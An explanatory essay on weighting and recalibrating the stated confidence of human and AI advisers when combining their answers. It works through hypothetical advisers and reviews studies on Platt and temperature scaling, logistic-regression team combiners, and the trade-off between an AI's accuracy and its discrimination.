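The human from the last section is calibrated and gives yes a probability of 25%, which is −1.10 in log-odds. The table shows the probability they should give yes after each adviser says yes, and the probability they would reach if they took the adviser's stated confidence at face value and multiplied the odds. G is a new adviser, described below.

| Adviser says yes at | Share correct | Weight | Human should move to | Face value gives |
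|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 95% | 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 86% |
| A, 65% | 65% | 0.62 | 38% | 38% |
| B, 95% | 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 86% |
| B, 65% | 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 38% |
| C, 95% | 50% | 0 | 25% | 86% |
| D, 99% | 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 97% |
| D, 90% | 65% | 0.62 | 38% | 75% |
| E, 80% | 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 57% |
| F, 95% | 95% | 2.94 | 86% | 86% |
| F, 50% | 50% | 0 | 25% | 25% |
| G, 95% | 20% | −1.39 | 8% | 86% |
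| G, 65% | 80% | 1.39 | 57% | 38% |

The human can accept the stated confidence of A, E and F without discounting it. E's answers always get the same weight, while F's get full weight when F is 95% confident and none when it is 50% confident. A combiner who knew only F's overall accuracy of 59% would give every answer a weight of 0.36, which is too much for the guesses and far too little for the fifth of answers given with 95% confidence.

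The human should ignore B's confidence but keep its answer. When B answers yes, the human should put the probability of yes at 57%, whether B reports 95% or 65% confidence. If they take B's confidence at face value, a report of 95% moves them too far towards yes. A report of 65% moves them too little, so they still lean towards no when B's answer should have tipped them to yes.

Mishandling B reduces accuracy as well as calibration. Suppose the combiner starts with no opinion and gets answers from B and from an independent colleague who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time. The colleague's weight is 0.85 and B's is 1.39, so the combiner should side with B whenever they disagree, and will be right 80% of the time. If the combiner takes B's confidence at face value, B gets a weight of only 0.62 when its stated confidence is 65%. The combiner then sides with the colleague on those questions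 and is right 75% of the time overall. Ignoring B altogether because its confidence is random lowers accuracy further, to 70%, because the combiner then has only the colleague's answers.

The human should discount C's answer to zero weight, at which point C's confidence no longer matters. For D, the human should rescale the confidence, from 99% to 95% and from 90% to 65%. After a yes from D at 90% confidence, the human should put the probability of yes at 38% and remain doubtful, whereas taking the 90% at face value would raise it to 75%.

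Sometimes an AI's stated confidence should be adjusted upward rather than discounted. In the study by Hegeman and colleagues, an AI image classifier judged whether white blood cells were blasts, immature cells that can be a sign of cancer. It was right about 94% of the time, but the probabilities it gave were too cautious for a system that accurate. A combiner who took them at face value would have given its answers too little weight.

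### An adviser who is wrong when sure

G gives 95% confidence on half the questions and is right on only 20% of them. It gives 65% confidence on the rest and is right on 80% of those. This could happen if an adviser is highly confident mainly on trick questions. G's overall accuracy is 50%, the same as C's, so anyone who checked only that figure would discard G.

When G answers "yes" with 95% confidence, the correct answer is probably no. The weight is ln(0.2 / 0.8) = −1.39, which lowers the human's probability of "yes" from 25% to 8%. A "no" at 95% would raise it from 25% to 57%. If the human reverses G's answers at 95% and keeps those at 65%, the resulting answers are right 80% of the time, which makes them as good as E's.

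*Delegation and Participation in Decentralized Governance* (2025) notes that accuracies equally far above and below 50% have voting weights of the same size and opposite sign. Berend and Kontorovich prove that a group's chance of error under the best rule is small if and only if the sum of (p − 0.5) × ln(p / (1 − p)) over its members is large, where p is each member's accuracy. Someone who is right 20% of the time adds 0.42 to that sum, and so does someone who is right 80% of the time, so the two are equally valuable to the group.

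The combiner should reverse an answer when fewer than half the answers at that confidence are correct. An AUROC below 0.5, such as G's 0.20, isn't enough to justify reversal. For example, an adviser who is right 70% of the time when it says 95% and 90% of the time when it says 65% also has an AUROC below 0.5, because it is more accurate when it is less confident. Both weights are positive (0.85 at 95% confidence and 2.20 at 65%), so the combiner should follow every answer but give more weight to the less confident ones.

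### Recalibration

Correcting D takes only a two-row table because D uses two levels of confidence. Most real advisers use many levels, and the record may hold only a few answers at each. Recalibration methods deal with this by using past answers with known outcomes to fit a curve from stated confidence to the share of answers that were correct.

Platt scaling, named after the computer scientist John Platt, fits an S-shaped logistic curve. When the input is a stated probability in log-odds, the curve is a straight line:

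- log-odds of being correct = a + b × log-odds of stated confidence

The number b stretches or shrinks the adviser's confidence, and a shifts all of it up or down. For D, b = 0.97 and a = −1.51 give exactly the right probability at both levels. D's error is almost entirely a shift, since D overstates the odds by a factor of about five at each level.

Hegeman and colleagues used a line of this form, with only b free to vary, to correct their overcautious classifier. Its reliability term fell from 0.036 to 0.005, and its accuracy didn't change. After the correction, the classifier gave probabilities of at most 10% or at least 90% on more than four-fifths of the images. The novices in their experiment, by contrast, were overconfident. Before they saw any AI output, the average b for their judgments was about 0.28, so a typical novice's 95% should have been about 70%. The human in the running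 example is calibrated, but a real person's confidence may need as much correction as the machine's.

Temperature scaling divides the scores behind a model's probabilities by a single number T, the temperature. On a yes/no question, this is the same as setting b to 1/T and a to zero. A temperature above 1 lowers the confidence. Fitting T to D's record by maximum likelihood gives a temperature of about 2, which turns 99% into 90% and 90% into 75%. D's average confidence falls from 94.5% to about 82.5%, close to its accuracy of 80%. But the correct figures are 95% and 65%, so the 90% is too low and the 75% is still too high, and the ECE falls only from 0.145 to 0.07.

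Isotonic regression assumes only that the share of correct answers never falls as confidence rises. Suppose an adviser gives equal numbers of answers at 60%, 70%, 80% and 90% confidence, and is right on 55%, 68%, 62% and 85% of them, respectively. The drop from 68% to 62% violates the assumption, so the method merges the two middle levels and assigns 65% to both. It can fit any curve that never falls, but with little data it may follow chance variation in the adviser's record.

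If b is positive, all of these methods keep the adviser's answers in the same order of confidence, except for the ties that isotonic regression creates. They can correct the level of D's confidence, but they can't give B the discrimination it lacks. Changing the order wouldn't help B either, because the curve's only input is B's label, which is unrelated to whether B is right. To separate B's right answers from its wrong ones, the combiner needs other information, such as the difficulty of the question.

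Keeping the order of the confidence levels is harmful for G, which is right more often at 65% confidence than at 95%. Isotonic regression merges the two levels and assigns 50% to both, and temperature scaling also pushes both towards 50%. The combiner would then give G a weight of zero and lose a good source. Platt scaling avoids this if b can be negative, and a value of about −1.2 recovers the correct accuracies of 80% at 65% confidence and 20% at 95%.

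### GPT-4.1 and the puzzle pieces

Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration*, measured how temperature scaling changes the confidence of GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model worked on a puzzle with a person who could see a target pattern of four blocks. The person described each piece in words, and the model had to pick it from a set of 24, many of which looked alike. Of the 554 placements for which the researchers knew the intended piece, 53.4% were correct.

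The study compared three measures of the model's confidence in each placement. The first was the probability the model assigned to the piece's number as it wrote its answer. The second was the same probability after temperature scaling, with the temperature fitted on separate data. The third came from a separate request asking the model to distribute probability across all 24 pieces.

| Measure of confidence | Average confidence | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
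|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw probability | 0.973 | 0.644 | 0.442 | 0.439 |
| After temperature scaling | 0.531 | 0.623 | 0.157 | 0.271 |
| Separate request | 0.547 | 0.648 | 0.152 | 0.253 |

The raw probabilities averaged 97%, but only slightly more than half of the answers were right. The fitted temperature was 16.5, which would reduce 99.9% to about 60% on a yes/no question. Scaling reduced average overconfidence from 0.44 to almost exactly zero. The AUROC dropped slightly, but the change was within sampling error.

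This isn't a pure test of an order-preserving correction. The researchers could see probabilities only for the model's 20 most likely tokens, so they gave any missing pieces a fixed low score before rescaling over all 24. The number of missing pieces varied from turn to turn, which changed how placements ranked by confidence. The AUROC stayed near 0.63, which agrees with the theory but is an empirical finding, because the reordering could have raised or lowered it.

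Confidence with an AUROC of 0.62 is still somewhat informative. Under the bell-curve formula from Li and Steyvers, average confidence is 0.44 standard deviations higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Placements with confidence one standard deviation above the midpoint would be right about 64% of the time, compared with about 42% for those one standard deviation below.

Zero average overconfidence also didn't mean good calibration. The ECE after scaling was still 0.157, about the same as for B, whose average confidence also matches its accuracy. Always stating 53.4% would have given a Brier score of 0.249, better than any of the three measures. Poelitz and colleagues describe the beliefs from the separate request as well calibrated, which seems generous given an ECE of 0.152. Rescaling with a more flexible curve, rather than a single temperature, might have done better.

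A calibration curve could not correct some of the models' errors. When the researchers replaced a board of distinct pieces with one full of look-alikes, the piece the models rated most likely changed on 38% of turns with images, usually to one of the look-alikes. The probability of the top-rated piece fell by about the same small amount whether or not the piece had changed, so the models stayed nearly as confident when they switched to the wrong one.

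The model's record also depended on which placements were counted. In a subset of 228 placements from the first two puzzles, accuracy was 36.4% and the AUROC of the separately requested beliefs was 0.5. Someone who relied on the share correct at a given confidence across all 554 placements would have trusted the model too much on these 228. The q in the weight formula has to come from questions similar to the one being answered.

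An adviser that is right half the time is still useful when there are 24 pieces to choose from. If an adviser picks the right one of m options with probability q, and its errors are spread evenly over the wrong ones, the weight of its answer against any one alternative is ln(q(m − 1) / (1 − q)), which is zero when q = 1/m. GPT-4.1 was right 53.4% of the time, which gives a weight of 3.3. But its errors tended to fall on pieces that resembled the right one, so its choice was much weaker evidence against a similar piece than against one of a different colour and pattern.

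### When is one source better for everyone?

Once a combiner has recalibrated every adviser, B is the same as E and D is the same as A. The advisers then differ only in how much they know. One source is Blackwell more informative than another if every decision-maker, whatever they stand to gain or lose, would do at least as well with the first as with the second. The statistician David Blackwell showed in 1951 that this is true exactly when one could imitate the second source by adding noise to the first one's reports or leaving things out of them.

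A is more informative than E in this sense, because anyone can turn A into E by replacing the number in each report with 80%. A is also more informative than F, because anyone can imitate F by passing on two-fifths of A's answers at 95% and replacing everything else with a coin flip marked 50%. C is the least informative, because anyone can imitate it with only a coin.

E and F can't imitate each other, so which one is better depends on the decision. Suppose someone with no other information can bet on yes or decline. The first bet wins $50 if the answer is yes and loses $50 if it is no. The second wins $10 or loses $90, so the probability of yes must be above 90% for them to expect a gain. The table gives their average gain per question if they bet only when they expect a gain.

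| Adviser | Win $50 or lose $50 | Win $10 or lose $90 |
|---|---|---|
| A | $15.00 | $1.25 |
| E | $15.00 | $0 |
| F | $4.50 | $0.50 |

E is better for the first bet because it is right more often. It is useless for the second because it never gives anyone more than 80% confidence, whereas F sometimes gives 95%. F becomes the better source once a bet on yes requires a probability above about 76%. The gains assume the person has recalibrated. Someone who accepted B's 95% at face value would take the second bet on a quarter of all questions and lose an average of $2.50 per question.

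Two sources with the same summary score can differ in how useful they are for a given decision. Hegeman and colleagues construct two perfectly calibrated sources with the same resolution, and therefore the same Brier score. The first gives the event a probability of 0% in a sixth of cases, 100% in another sixth and 50% in the rest. The second always gives either 21% or 79%. A doctor who treats patients whenever the probability of disease exceeds 25% does better with the first source, while one whose threshold is 50% does better with the second.

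Blackwell's ranking compares sources used alone, so a person who already has some information may learn more from a lower-ranked source. Someone who has just heard from A would learn nothing from a second copy of A that repeats the same reports, but would learn something from an independent F, even though A is the better source for anyone who can consult only one.

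## Can weights be fitted from data without punishing an accurate source?

The weights in the last section came from complete records, which showed that B was right 80% of the time at both of its confidence levels, so its answers deserved a weight of 1.39. In practice, a combiner is more likely to have a few hundred past answers, with confidence spread over a scale, and has to estimate the weights by fitting a formula. If the formula is too simple, it can give an accurate source too little weight because the source's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

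### One weight for each team member

The method of Yáñez and colleagues, which appeared in the journal *Patterns* in 2025, is a logistic regression. On each question, the combiner arbitrarily calls one of the two options "first". Each member's report becomes a signed confidence x, which is positive if the member chose the first option and negative if they chose the second. For a human H and a machine M, the formula is:

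- log-odds that the first option is correct = β₀ + β_H × x_H + β_M × x_M

The regression chooses the constant β₀ and the weights β_H and β_M that make the known correct answers as probable as possible. Members can state confidence on different scales because each weight converts its member's scale to log-odds. Suppose the human's weight is 0.02, the machine's is 0.5, and β₀ is zero. If the human picks the first option at 70 on a 100-point slider and the machine picks the second with a confidence score of 2, the log-odds of the first option are 0.02 × 70 − 0.5 × 2 = 0.4, which gives it a 60% chance of being correct. Each additional member adds a term. A member's weight also depends on who else is in the team, because the regression divides the weight between members who make the same mistakes.

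To test a team, the researchers removed one question, fitted the weights on the others, and had the team answer the question they had removed. They repeated this for every question, so they never tested the weights on a question used to fit them. As a check, they randomly shuffled the members' answers, and accuracy fell to about chance.

### What the fit does to B

Suppose the combiner enters B's confidence as log-odds, which are 2.94 for 95% and 0.62 for 65%. The best single weight is the one that satisfies

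- 2.94 × (0.80 − p₉₅) + 0.62 × (0.80 − p₆₅) = 0

where p₉₅ and p₆₅ are the shares of correct answers that the formula predicts at the two levels. Both should be 80%, but a single weight forces an answer at 95% to count 4.8 times as much as one at 65%. The solution is a weight of about 0.575. B's answers at 95% then count 1.69 and those at 65% count 0.36, instead of 1.39 each, and the formula expects them to be right 84% and 59% of the time. B's average weight falls to 1.02, so it loses influence overall.

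More data wouldn't help, because the fitted weight would still be 0.575 after a million answers. Applied to B alone, this regression is the same as temperature scaling with a temperature of 1.74.

The penalty can make the team less accurate. The independent colleague from the last section, who always says 70% and is right 70% of the time, should get a weight of 0.85. If the combiner fits both members' weights together, the colleague outweighs B whenever B says 65%. The team is then right 75% of the time instead of 80%, which is no better than if the combiner had used B's stated confidence without fitting any weights.

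The size of the penalty depends on the scale. If the combiner enters plain percentages, 95 is only about 1.5 times 65, and B's answers get weights of 1.61 and 1.10. B then wins every disagreement with the colleague, as it should, and the team loses nothing. But on a slider from 1 to 100, an answer at 90 has to count nine times as much as one at 10.

### Squashing the confidence

Yáñez and colleagues foresaw this penalty. Their remedy is to pass each member's confidence x, before giving it a sign, through the function

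- f(x) = 1 + (x − 1) / (1 + α|x − 1|)

Each member has its own α, which the combiner fits along with the weights. At α = 0, the function returns x unchanged. As α grows, f(x) gets closer to 1 for every x, because it can never differ from 1 by more than 1/α. Every answer from that member then counts the same, and the regression only has to estimate how accurate the member is. For B, the results are:

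| α | 95% enters as | 65% enters as | Fitted weight | Answers at 95% count | Answers at 65% count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.94 | 0.62 | 0.575 | 1.69 | 0.36 |
| 1 | 1.66 | 0.72 | 1.05 | 1.75 | 0.76 |
| 10 | 1.10 | 0.92 | 1.37 | 1.50 | 1.26 |
| 100 | 1.01 | 0.99 | 1.39 | 1.40 | 1.37 |

The function solves B's problem but not D's or G's. D's answers at 99% should get 4.8 times the weight of its answers at 90%, but their log-odds are only 2.1 times as large. Squashing narrows the second ratio, which should be wider for D. G's answers should get a negative weight at 95% and a positive one at 65%, but f(x) can't change the sign of one without changing the sign of the other.

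### Separate weights for the answer and the confidence

A regression can also avoid the penalty by giving each member two weights, although this isn't among the variants that Yáñez and colleagues tested. Let s be +1 if the member chose the first option and −1 if they chose the second, let c be their confidence in log-odds, and let m be their average c over past questions. The member then contributes

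- u × s + v × s × (c − m)

The weight u is what an answer counts at average confidence, and v is how much that changes as confidence rises or falls. If confidence is random, v comes out at zero and u carries the member's accuracy. With enough data, the fit gives these values:

| Adviser | u | v | High-confidence answers count | Low-confidence answers count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.78 | 1.00 | 2.94 | 0.62 |
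| B | 1.39 | 0 | 1.39 | 1.39 |
| D | 1.78 | 0.97 | 2.94 | 0.62 |
| G | 0 | −1.19 | −1.39 | 1.39 |

The regression gives all four advisers appropriate weights. For a single adviser, this is equivalent to Platt scaling, but the regression fits the whole team at once. Subtracting the average m doesn't change the predictions, but it makes u easier to interpret. Without it, u would be the weight of an answer given at 50% confidence, which B never states.

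Both of the simpler formulas are special cases. Setting v to zero removes confidence from the formula, and setting u to v × m gives the original formula with one weight. The more flexible formula requires fitting one more number per member, and in a small sample v will rarely be exactly zero even when the confidence is random. The squashing function has the same drawback, since it adds an α for each member.

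### The neuroscience test

In the first of two tests, 171 neuroscience experts each saw three pairs of abstracts. One abstract in each pair came from the *Journal of Neuroscience*, and the other was a copy in which GPT-4 had changed the results, for example from "decreases" to "increases". The experts chose the version they thought was real and rated their confidence on a slider. After exclusions, Yáñez and colleagues had 503 judgments on 100 pairs. The machine members were three Llama 2 models, released by Meta in 2023 and now several generations old.

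The experts were right about 70% of the time, and all three models did better. Yáñez and colleagues call the margin small in an earlier version of the paper, from August 2024. They chose the models and questions partly to keep it small, because a human can add little to a model that is rarely wrong. The three models can form seven teams without a human, and adding a human made all seven more accurate.

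The researchers then set every confidence score to 1, so that only the answers counted. Adding a human no longer helped reliably (P = 0.36), and the teams were less accurate than with the original scores. The significance tests are only rough guides, because the teams share members and all judged the same 100 pairs.

This result is partly arithmetic. In a team of one human and one model with fixed weights, whoever has the larger weight wins every disagreement, so the team's answer is always that member's answer. Adding a human therefore can't improve on a single model unless someone's weight varies from question to question. Three of the seven comparisons involved a team of this kind.

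The version with a fitted α did no better than the plain formula (P = 0.48). Neither did versions with interaction terms, such as the human's signed confidence multiplied by a model's. These results are very little evidence about how to treat an adviser like B, whose confidence is random, because every expert and model in the test was correct more often when more confident.

The experts show a mild form of B's problem. They were right 63% of the time when their rating fell in the lowest third of the slider, which justifies a weight of 0.54, and 82% of the time in the highest third, which justifies 1.51, or 2.8 times as much. If typical ratings lie near the middle of each third, at about 17 and 83, multiplying every rating by the same weight makes that ratio almost five, which undervalues the experts' hesitant answers relative to their confident ones. The paper measures only how often teams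 were right, and a wrong weight affects that only when it changes which side wins, so the team's stated probabilities could have been noticeably off without lowering its score.

The regression also fitted a single weight for all the human experts. Each expert judged only three pairs, so "the human" in a team changed from one question to the next. The regression therefore could not have detected an expert who was accurate but had random confidence.

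A direct test would be easy to run on the same data, which are public. It would shuffle only a member's confidence and leave the answers alone, whereas Yáñez and colleagues shuffled the answers for their check. That would turn the member into B, and the test could then compare the plain formula, the squashing function and the pair of weights on equal terms.

### Noisy images

In the second test, 145 people and five image classifiers sorted photographs of everyday things, such as chairs, dogs and aeroplanes, into 16 classes. The photographs were distorted with noise, and the people rated their confidence as low, medium or high. At the higher of the two noise levels, most of the classifiers were more accurate than the humans, but adding a human still improved every team.

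In this test, removing confidence did no detectable harm to teams that included a human (P = 0.39), and machine-only teams did better without it (P < 0.01). Yáñez and colleagues write in their discussion that weighting by confidence was equal to or better than ignoring it in both tasks, which doesn't fit their result for the machine-only teams.

An earlier analysis suggests that confidence on these images had some value. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, the source of the images and human ratings, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) paired one human with one classifier and measured how much each kind of confidence added to the pair's accuracy. The table gives the accuracy of these pairs, averaged over the five classifiers, for a version of the model that also learns which classes each member tends to confuse.

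| Confidence used | Least noise | Most noise |
|---|---|---|
| Human's and machine's | 93.3% | 74.8% |
| Machine's only | 92.8% | 73.8% |
| Human's only | 91.1% | 70.1% |
| Neither | 90.1% | 67.4% |

Using both human and machine confidence gained more than seven percentage points on the noisiest images. Machine confidence helped more, probably because a classifier gives a probability for all 16 classes while a person gives one rating for the class they chose. Human ratings helped too, so confidence was informative on these images. More likely, the regression with one weight per member made poor use of it. Nobody has shown this directly, and the two studies differ in other ways, including the teams they compared.

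### The earlier Bayesian model

Steyvers and colleagues model how members produce their reports. On each image, every member has a hidden score for each class. The score for the correct class is higher on average than the others, by an amount that reflects the member's ability. Two members' scores can be correlated, and the model estimates how strongly. A classifier's scores can be seen in its probabilities, but because a person's can't be seen, the model assumes that the person usually picks the class with the highest score and then turns that score into a rating of low, medium or high.

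One number in the model controls how randomly the person's score becomes a rating. If an accurate person's ratings were pure noise, the fit could make that step almost entirely random, so the rating would carry no information and the person's answer would keep its value. The model can therefore treat a human like B correctly, at least in principle. It has no such step for the classifier. It uses the classifier's probabilities directly as scores, and with bell curves of equal width the evidence is proportional to the score, just as in the regression, so the model would still penalize a machine like B.

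Yáñez and colleagues report that their regression was more accurate than the Bayesian model on the three neuroscience teams of one human and one model, and that it ran in seconds while the Bayesian model took 12 to 13 days. But they had reduced the 100-point slider to three levels to make the Bayesian model manageable, and they suggest that this may have made it less accurate. On the less noisy images, where people had only three levels to choose from, the two methods did equally well for teams of one human and one machine. *Bayesian Inference for Correlated Human Experts and Classifiers* (Kelly, 2025) develops a related model for several experts whose judgments are correlated, and uses it to estimate whether consulting another expert is worthwhile.

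### Using only the human's answer

Another option is never to ask the human for confidence. In 2021, Kerrigan, Smyth and Steyvers, in *Combining Human Predictions with Model Probabilities via Confusion Matrices and Calibration*, proposed a method that needs only the human's answer and the machine's probabilities. It summarises the human's record in a confusion matrix, a table of how often the human says each class when each class is correct. If the human says class i, the combined probability of class j is

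- P(j) ∝ P(human says i | j is correct) × recalibrated machine probability of j

This is Bayes' theorem, with the classifier's probabilities as the starting point and the human's answer as the evidence. It assumes that the classifier's output and the human's answer are independent once the correct class is known. In one example, a noisy photograph shows a bear. The human says "dog", and the classifier gives "bear" 86%, which recalibration lowers to 78%. Adding the human's answer lowers "bear" to 74% and raises "dog", but the team still answers correctly.

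The method works well on images. On small photographs in ten classes, the human was wrong 4.6% of the time, the classifier 6.1% and the combination 2.9%. On the noisy images, the figures were 10.0%, 11.1% and 6.6%. As few as ten images with known answers were enough to fit a useful combination, because the method starts by assuming that the human is equally accurate on every class and then corrects this using the data. Kerrigan and colleagues also tried using only the classifier's answers, without its probabilities. That combination failed on the small photographs and needed a lot of data on the noisy images.

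If B is the human, this method ignores its confidence and gives its answers their full weight of 1.39. If B is the machine, the method recalibrates its confidence with a single temperature and produces the same 1.69 and 0.36 as the regression. The method also puts a human like A at a disadvantage, because it discards confidence that would have helped.

In another experiment, Kerrigan and colleagues changed a classifier's confidence without changing its answers. When they inflated its probabilities, the team's answer was nearly always the classifier's, and the team's error rate approached the classifier's own. When they flattened the probabilities, the team's answer was nearly always the human's. The team did best in between, near the point where the classifier was well calibrated.

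Suppose the human is right 80% of the time on yes/no questions, so the odds that their answer is correct are 4 to 1. To outweigh those odds, the machine must give the opposite answer a probability above 80%. Doing so corrects the team's answer if the human is wrong and makes it wrong if the human is right. A machine whose confidence never exceeds 80% therefore never changes the team's choice, even if it is accurate.

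### Combining scores with assumed weights

Choosing a combiner's weights in advance, instead of fitting them, can also do harm. *Calibrated Trust, Not Sharper Prediction* (Saka, August 2026) tested a pipeline that merges evidence in cases from the European Court of Human Rights. GPT-5.5 read the facts of each case and estimated the probability that the court had found a violation. It also scored each paragraph from 0 to 1 for how strongly it pointed to a violation, and the pipeline combined these scores by several rules, including multiplying odds. The comparison covers 200 cases, half with a violation. All the scores come from one model, so this isn't a test of a human-AI team. Saka, the sole author, works at a legal-AI company.

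| Method | AUROC | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5's own probability for the case | 0.851 | 0.205 | 0.207 |
| Paragraph scores through the pipeline | 0.783 | 0.463 | 0.453 |
| Simple average of the paragraph scores | – | 0.125 | 0.212 |

The AUROC here is the type 1 version, which measures how well the probabilities separate cases with a violation from cases without one. The fall from 0.851 to 0.783 may be partly chance, as the confidence intervals overlap, and the fall for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 was only from 0.830 to 0.816. The damage to calibration is much clearer, as the ECE more than doubled for both models. A plain average of GPT-5.5's paragraph scores was better calibrated than the model's own probability for the case.

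Saka traces the problem to the base rate. The court found a violation in 89.8% of the training cases. The pipeline starts from that figure and counts a paragraph as evidence of a violation only if it scores higher. Easwaran and colleagues use the same kind of correction for the three friends in Southern California, and it works there because all three friends start from 80%. But nothing suggests that GPT-5.5 or Claude started from 89.8% when scoring a paragraph.

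In one case where the court found a violation, Claude gave nine paragraphs scores between 0.56 and 0.97, with an average of 0.79. All nine were above 0.5, but only four were above 0.898, and multiplying the odds produced a 12% probability of violation. Saka writes that the mismatch pulls probabilities towards the more common outcome, but in this case it did the opposite. Elsewhere in the paper, multiplying about 25 such ratios per case gave 96% of cases a probability of 0.000. On a sample with equal numbers of each outcome, giving every case a probability near zero would produce an ECE and a Brier score of about 0.5, close to the pipeline's 0.46 and 0.45.

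Correcting the base rate alone wouldn't have been enough. With a break-even point of 50%, multiplying the same nine scores gives a probability above 99.9999%. That is on the right side, but it treats nine paragraphs about one family's dispute as independent evidence. Saka gets sensible results by averaging the scores, which gives 79% here, or by shrinking each paragraph's weight as the number of paragraphs grows, which gives 69%. A regression fitted to the outcomes of past cases could have found a suitable weight and break-even point.

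Saka argues that the pipeline is still valuable for deciding which cases a lawyer should review. With the worst combining rule dropped, it sent 87% of the cases GPT-5.5 would have got wrong to review, compared with 68% when cases were selected using the model's own probability. But it also sent 78% of all cases to review, compared with 41%. The reported figures imply that, among the cases not sent to review, the pipeline was wrong about 20% of the time and GPT-5.5 alone about 12%. A later version with recalibration and stricter thresholds was right on 96.8% of the cases it decided alone, but it decided only 14% of cases and took its paragraph scores from a simple word-frequency model instead of GPT-5.5.

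## When does better confidence help a team more than better accuracy?

Suppose a team can consult one of two AI systems. The first is right 66% of the time, but its confidence is unrelated to whether it is right. The second is right 55% of the time, but its confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones almost perfectly. If the team had to copy the AI's answer every time, it would do better with the first system. But a human who can answer some of the questions alone may do better with the second, because they can use its confidence to decide when to rely on their own judgment.

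Li and Steyvers analyze this trade-off in a model where the human either keeps their own answer to each question or takes the AI's. In the simplest version, the human is calibrated, has the same confidence h on every question, and knows how often the AI is right at each level of its confidence.

### The switch point

The model uses the two bell curves from the AUROC formula given earlier. Let μ₁ be the centre for right answers, μ₀ the centre for wrong ones and σ the standard deviation, so that d = (μ₁ − μ₀)/σ. If the AI's overall accuracy is θ and it states confidence x (in log-odds), Bayes' theorem gives:

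- log-odds that the AI is right = log-odds of θ + (d/σ) × (x − (μ₁ + μ₀)/2)

The AI is more likely to be right as x rises, so there is a single level at which it is exactly as likely to be right as the human. Li and Steyvers call this the switch point. Setting the formula equal to the log-odds of h gives:

- switch point = (μ₁ + μ₀)/2 + (σ/d) × (log-odds of h − log-odds of θ)

The human should take the AI's answer when its stated confidence is above this level and keep their own when it is below. Suppose an AI is right 66% of the time, and its confidence averages 1.5 in log-odds when it is right and 0.5 when it is wrong, with a standard deviation of 1 in both cases. A human who is 55% sure should switch when the AI states at least 63%, and a human who is 80% sure should switch only when it states at least 85%.

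This AI is overconfident around the switch point, since the answers it gives with 63% confidence are right only 55% of the time. A human who compared the two stated numbers directly would switch to the AI's answer too early. But if the human knows the AI's record, the overconfidence does no harm. Adding a constant to all the AI's log-odds would move the switch point by the same amount, so the human would still take the AI's answer on the same questions.

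### Team accuracy

The accuracy of the team therefore depends only on h, θ and d:

- team accuracy = h × [θΦ(r) + (1 − θ)Φ(r + d)] + θ × [1 − Φ(r)]
- r = (log-odds of h − log-odds of θ)/d − d/2

Here Φ(r) is the share of the AI's right answers that fall below the switch point, and Φ(r + d) is the share of its wrong answers that do. The first part of the formula covers questions the human gets right by keeping their own answer, and the second covers questions they get right by taking the AI's.

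Suppose a human and an AI are each right 55% of the time, and the AI has an AUROC of 0.99. Then d is 3.29 and r is −1.645, so 5% of the AI's right answers and 95% of its wrong ones fall below the switch point. The human keeps their own answer on 45.5% of questions and is right on 55% of those, which adds 25.0 percentage points to the team's accuracy. The AI's right answers above the switch point add another 52.3 points. The team is therefore right 77% of the time, compared with 55% for either member alone.

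The human learns nothing from the confidence of the 66%-accurate AI whose AUROC is 0.5, so the best they can do is take its answer every time and be right 66% of the time.

With perfect discrimination, the human would answer exactly the questions the AI gets wrong, so team accuracy would be θ + (1 − θ)h. Discrimination can therefore raise accuracy above the AI's own by at most (1 − θ)h, the share of questions where the AI is wrong and the human is right. For the 55%-accurate AI, this is 25 points, well above the 11 points of accuracy the team gives up by choosing it.

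AUROCs near 0.99 are rare, and the benefit shrinks quickly at lower values. GPT-4.1 had an AUROC of about 0.64 in the puzzle experiment described earlier. If the 66%-accurate AI had an AUROC of 0.65, a human who is right 55% of the time could raise the team's accuracy only to 67.4%. The team would do slightly better with an AI that was right 68% of the time and had random confidence. Giving up some accuracy for better confidence is worthwhile again at an AUROC of 0.80, where a 60%-accurate AI gives a team accuracy of 69%, compared with 66% from the more accurate AI with random confidence.

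A team may not often have to choose between better confidence and better accuracy, because accurate models tend to have better discrimination too. Li and Steyvers examined 102 versions of older open-source language models, such as Llama 2, and found a correlation of 0.84 between accuracy and AUROC on a reading-comprehension benchmark. For image classifiers, the correlation was 0.90. Some models were exceptions, including three Llama versions with low accuracy and high AUROC.

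### When the human has little to add

Li and Steyvers write that the advantage of better confidence disappears when the human performs at chance. Their example is a human who is right 1% of the time, which is far below chance on most tests. The formula gives these results at other levels of human accuracy:

| Human's accuracy | Team with 55%-accurate AI, AUROC 0.99 | Team with 66%-accurate AI, AUROC 0.50 |
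|---|---|---|
| 55% | 77% | 66% |
| 50% | 75% | 66% |
| 25% | 64% | 66% |
| 1% | 55% | 66% |

The more accurate AI becomes the better choice once the human's accuracy falls below about 29%. Someone guessing among four options is right 25% of the time, so they do better with the more accurate AI. They could still use the other AI's confidence to tell which of its answers are probably wrong, but replacing those answers with guesses would help little.

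On yes/no questions, chance is 50%, and the table still shows better results with the AI that has better confidence, because a coin flip is right more often than an answer that is almost certainly wrong. But the human could do even better by reversing the AI's unconfident answers, as with adviser G, an option the model doesn't include. Accepting the confident answers and reversing the unconfident ones would be right 95% of the time, without using the human's own judgment.

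Li and Steyvers also extend the formula to a human whose confidence varies from question to question, and the trade-off looks much the same. This human can be more accurate than the simple formula allows, because they can keep their own answer when unusually sure of it.

### The experiment with coloured dots

To test the theory, Li and Steyvers recruited 110 people online. In each of 100 trials, a participant watched dots in four colours move down the screen for three seconds and then judged which colour was most common. The correct colour had 150 dots and the others had 100 each. Participants rated their confidence from 0 to 100, saw an AI's answer and confidence, and could then change their own. They learned the correct answer at the end of every trial.

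Each participant worked with one of five AIs, whose accuracy and AUROC the researchers had set. The last column below gives the simple formula's prediction for a human with 55% accuracy, the participants' average before they saw the AI's answer.

| AI's accuracy | AI's AUROC | Participants' accuracy before advice | After advice | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 66% | 0.50 | 57% | 67% | 66% |
| 66% | 0.76 | 55% | 69% | 71% |
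| 66% | 0.89 | 53% | 73% | 76% |
| 66% | 0.99 | 53% | 78% | 82% |
| 55% | 0.99 | 57% | 78% | 77% |

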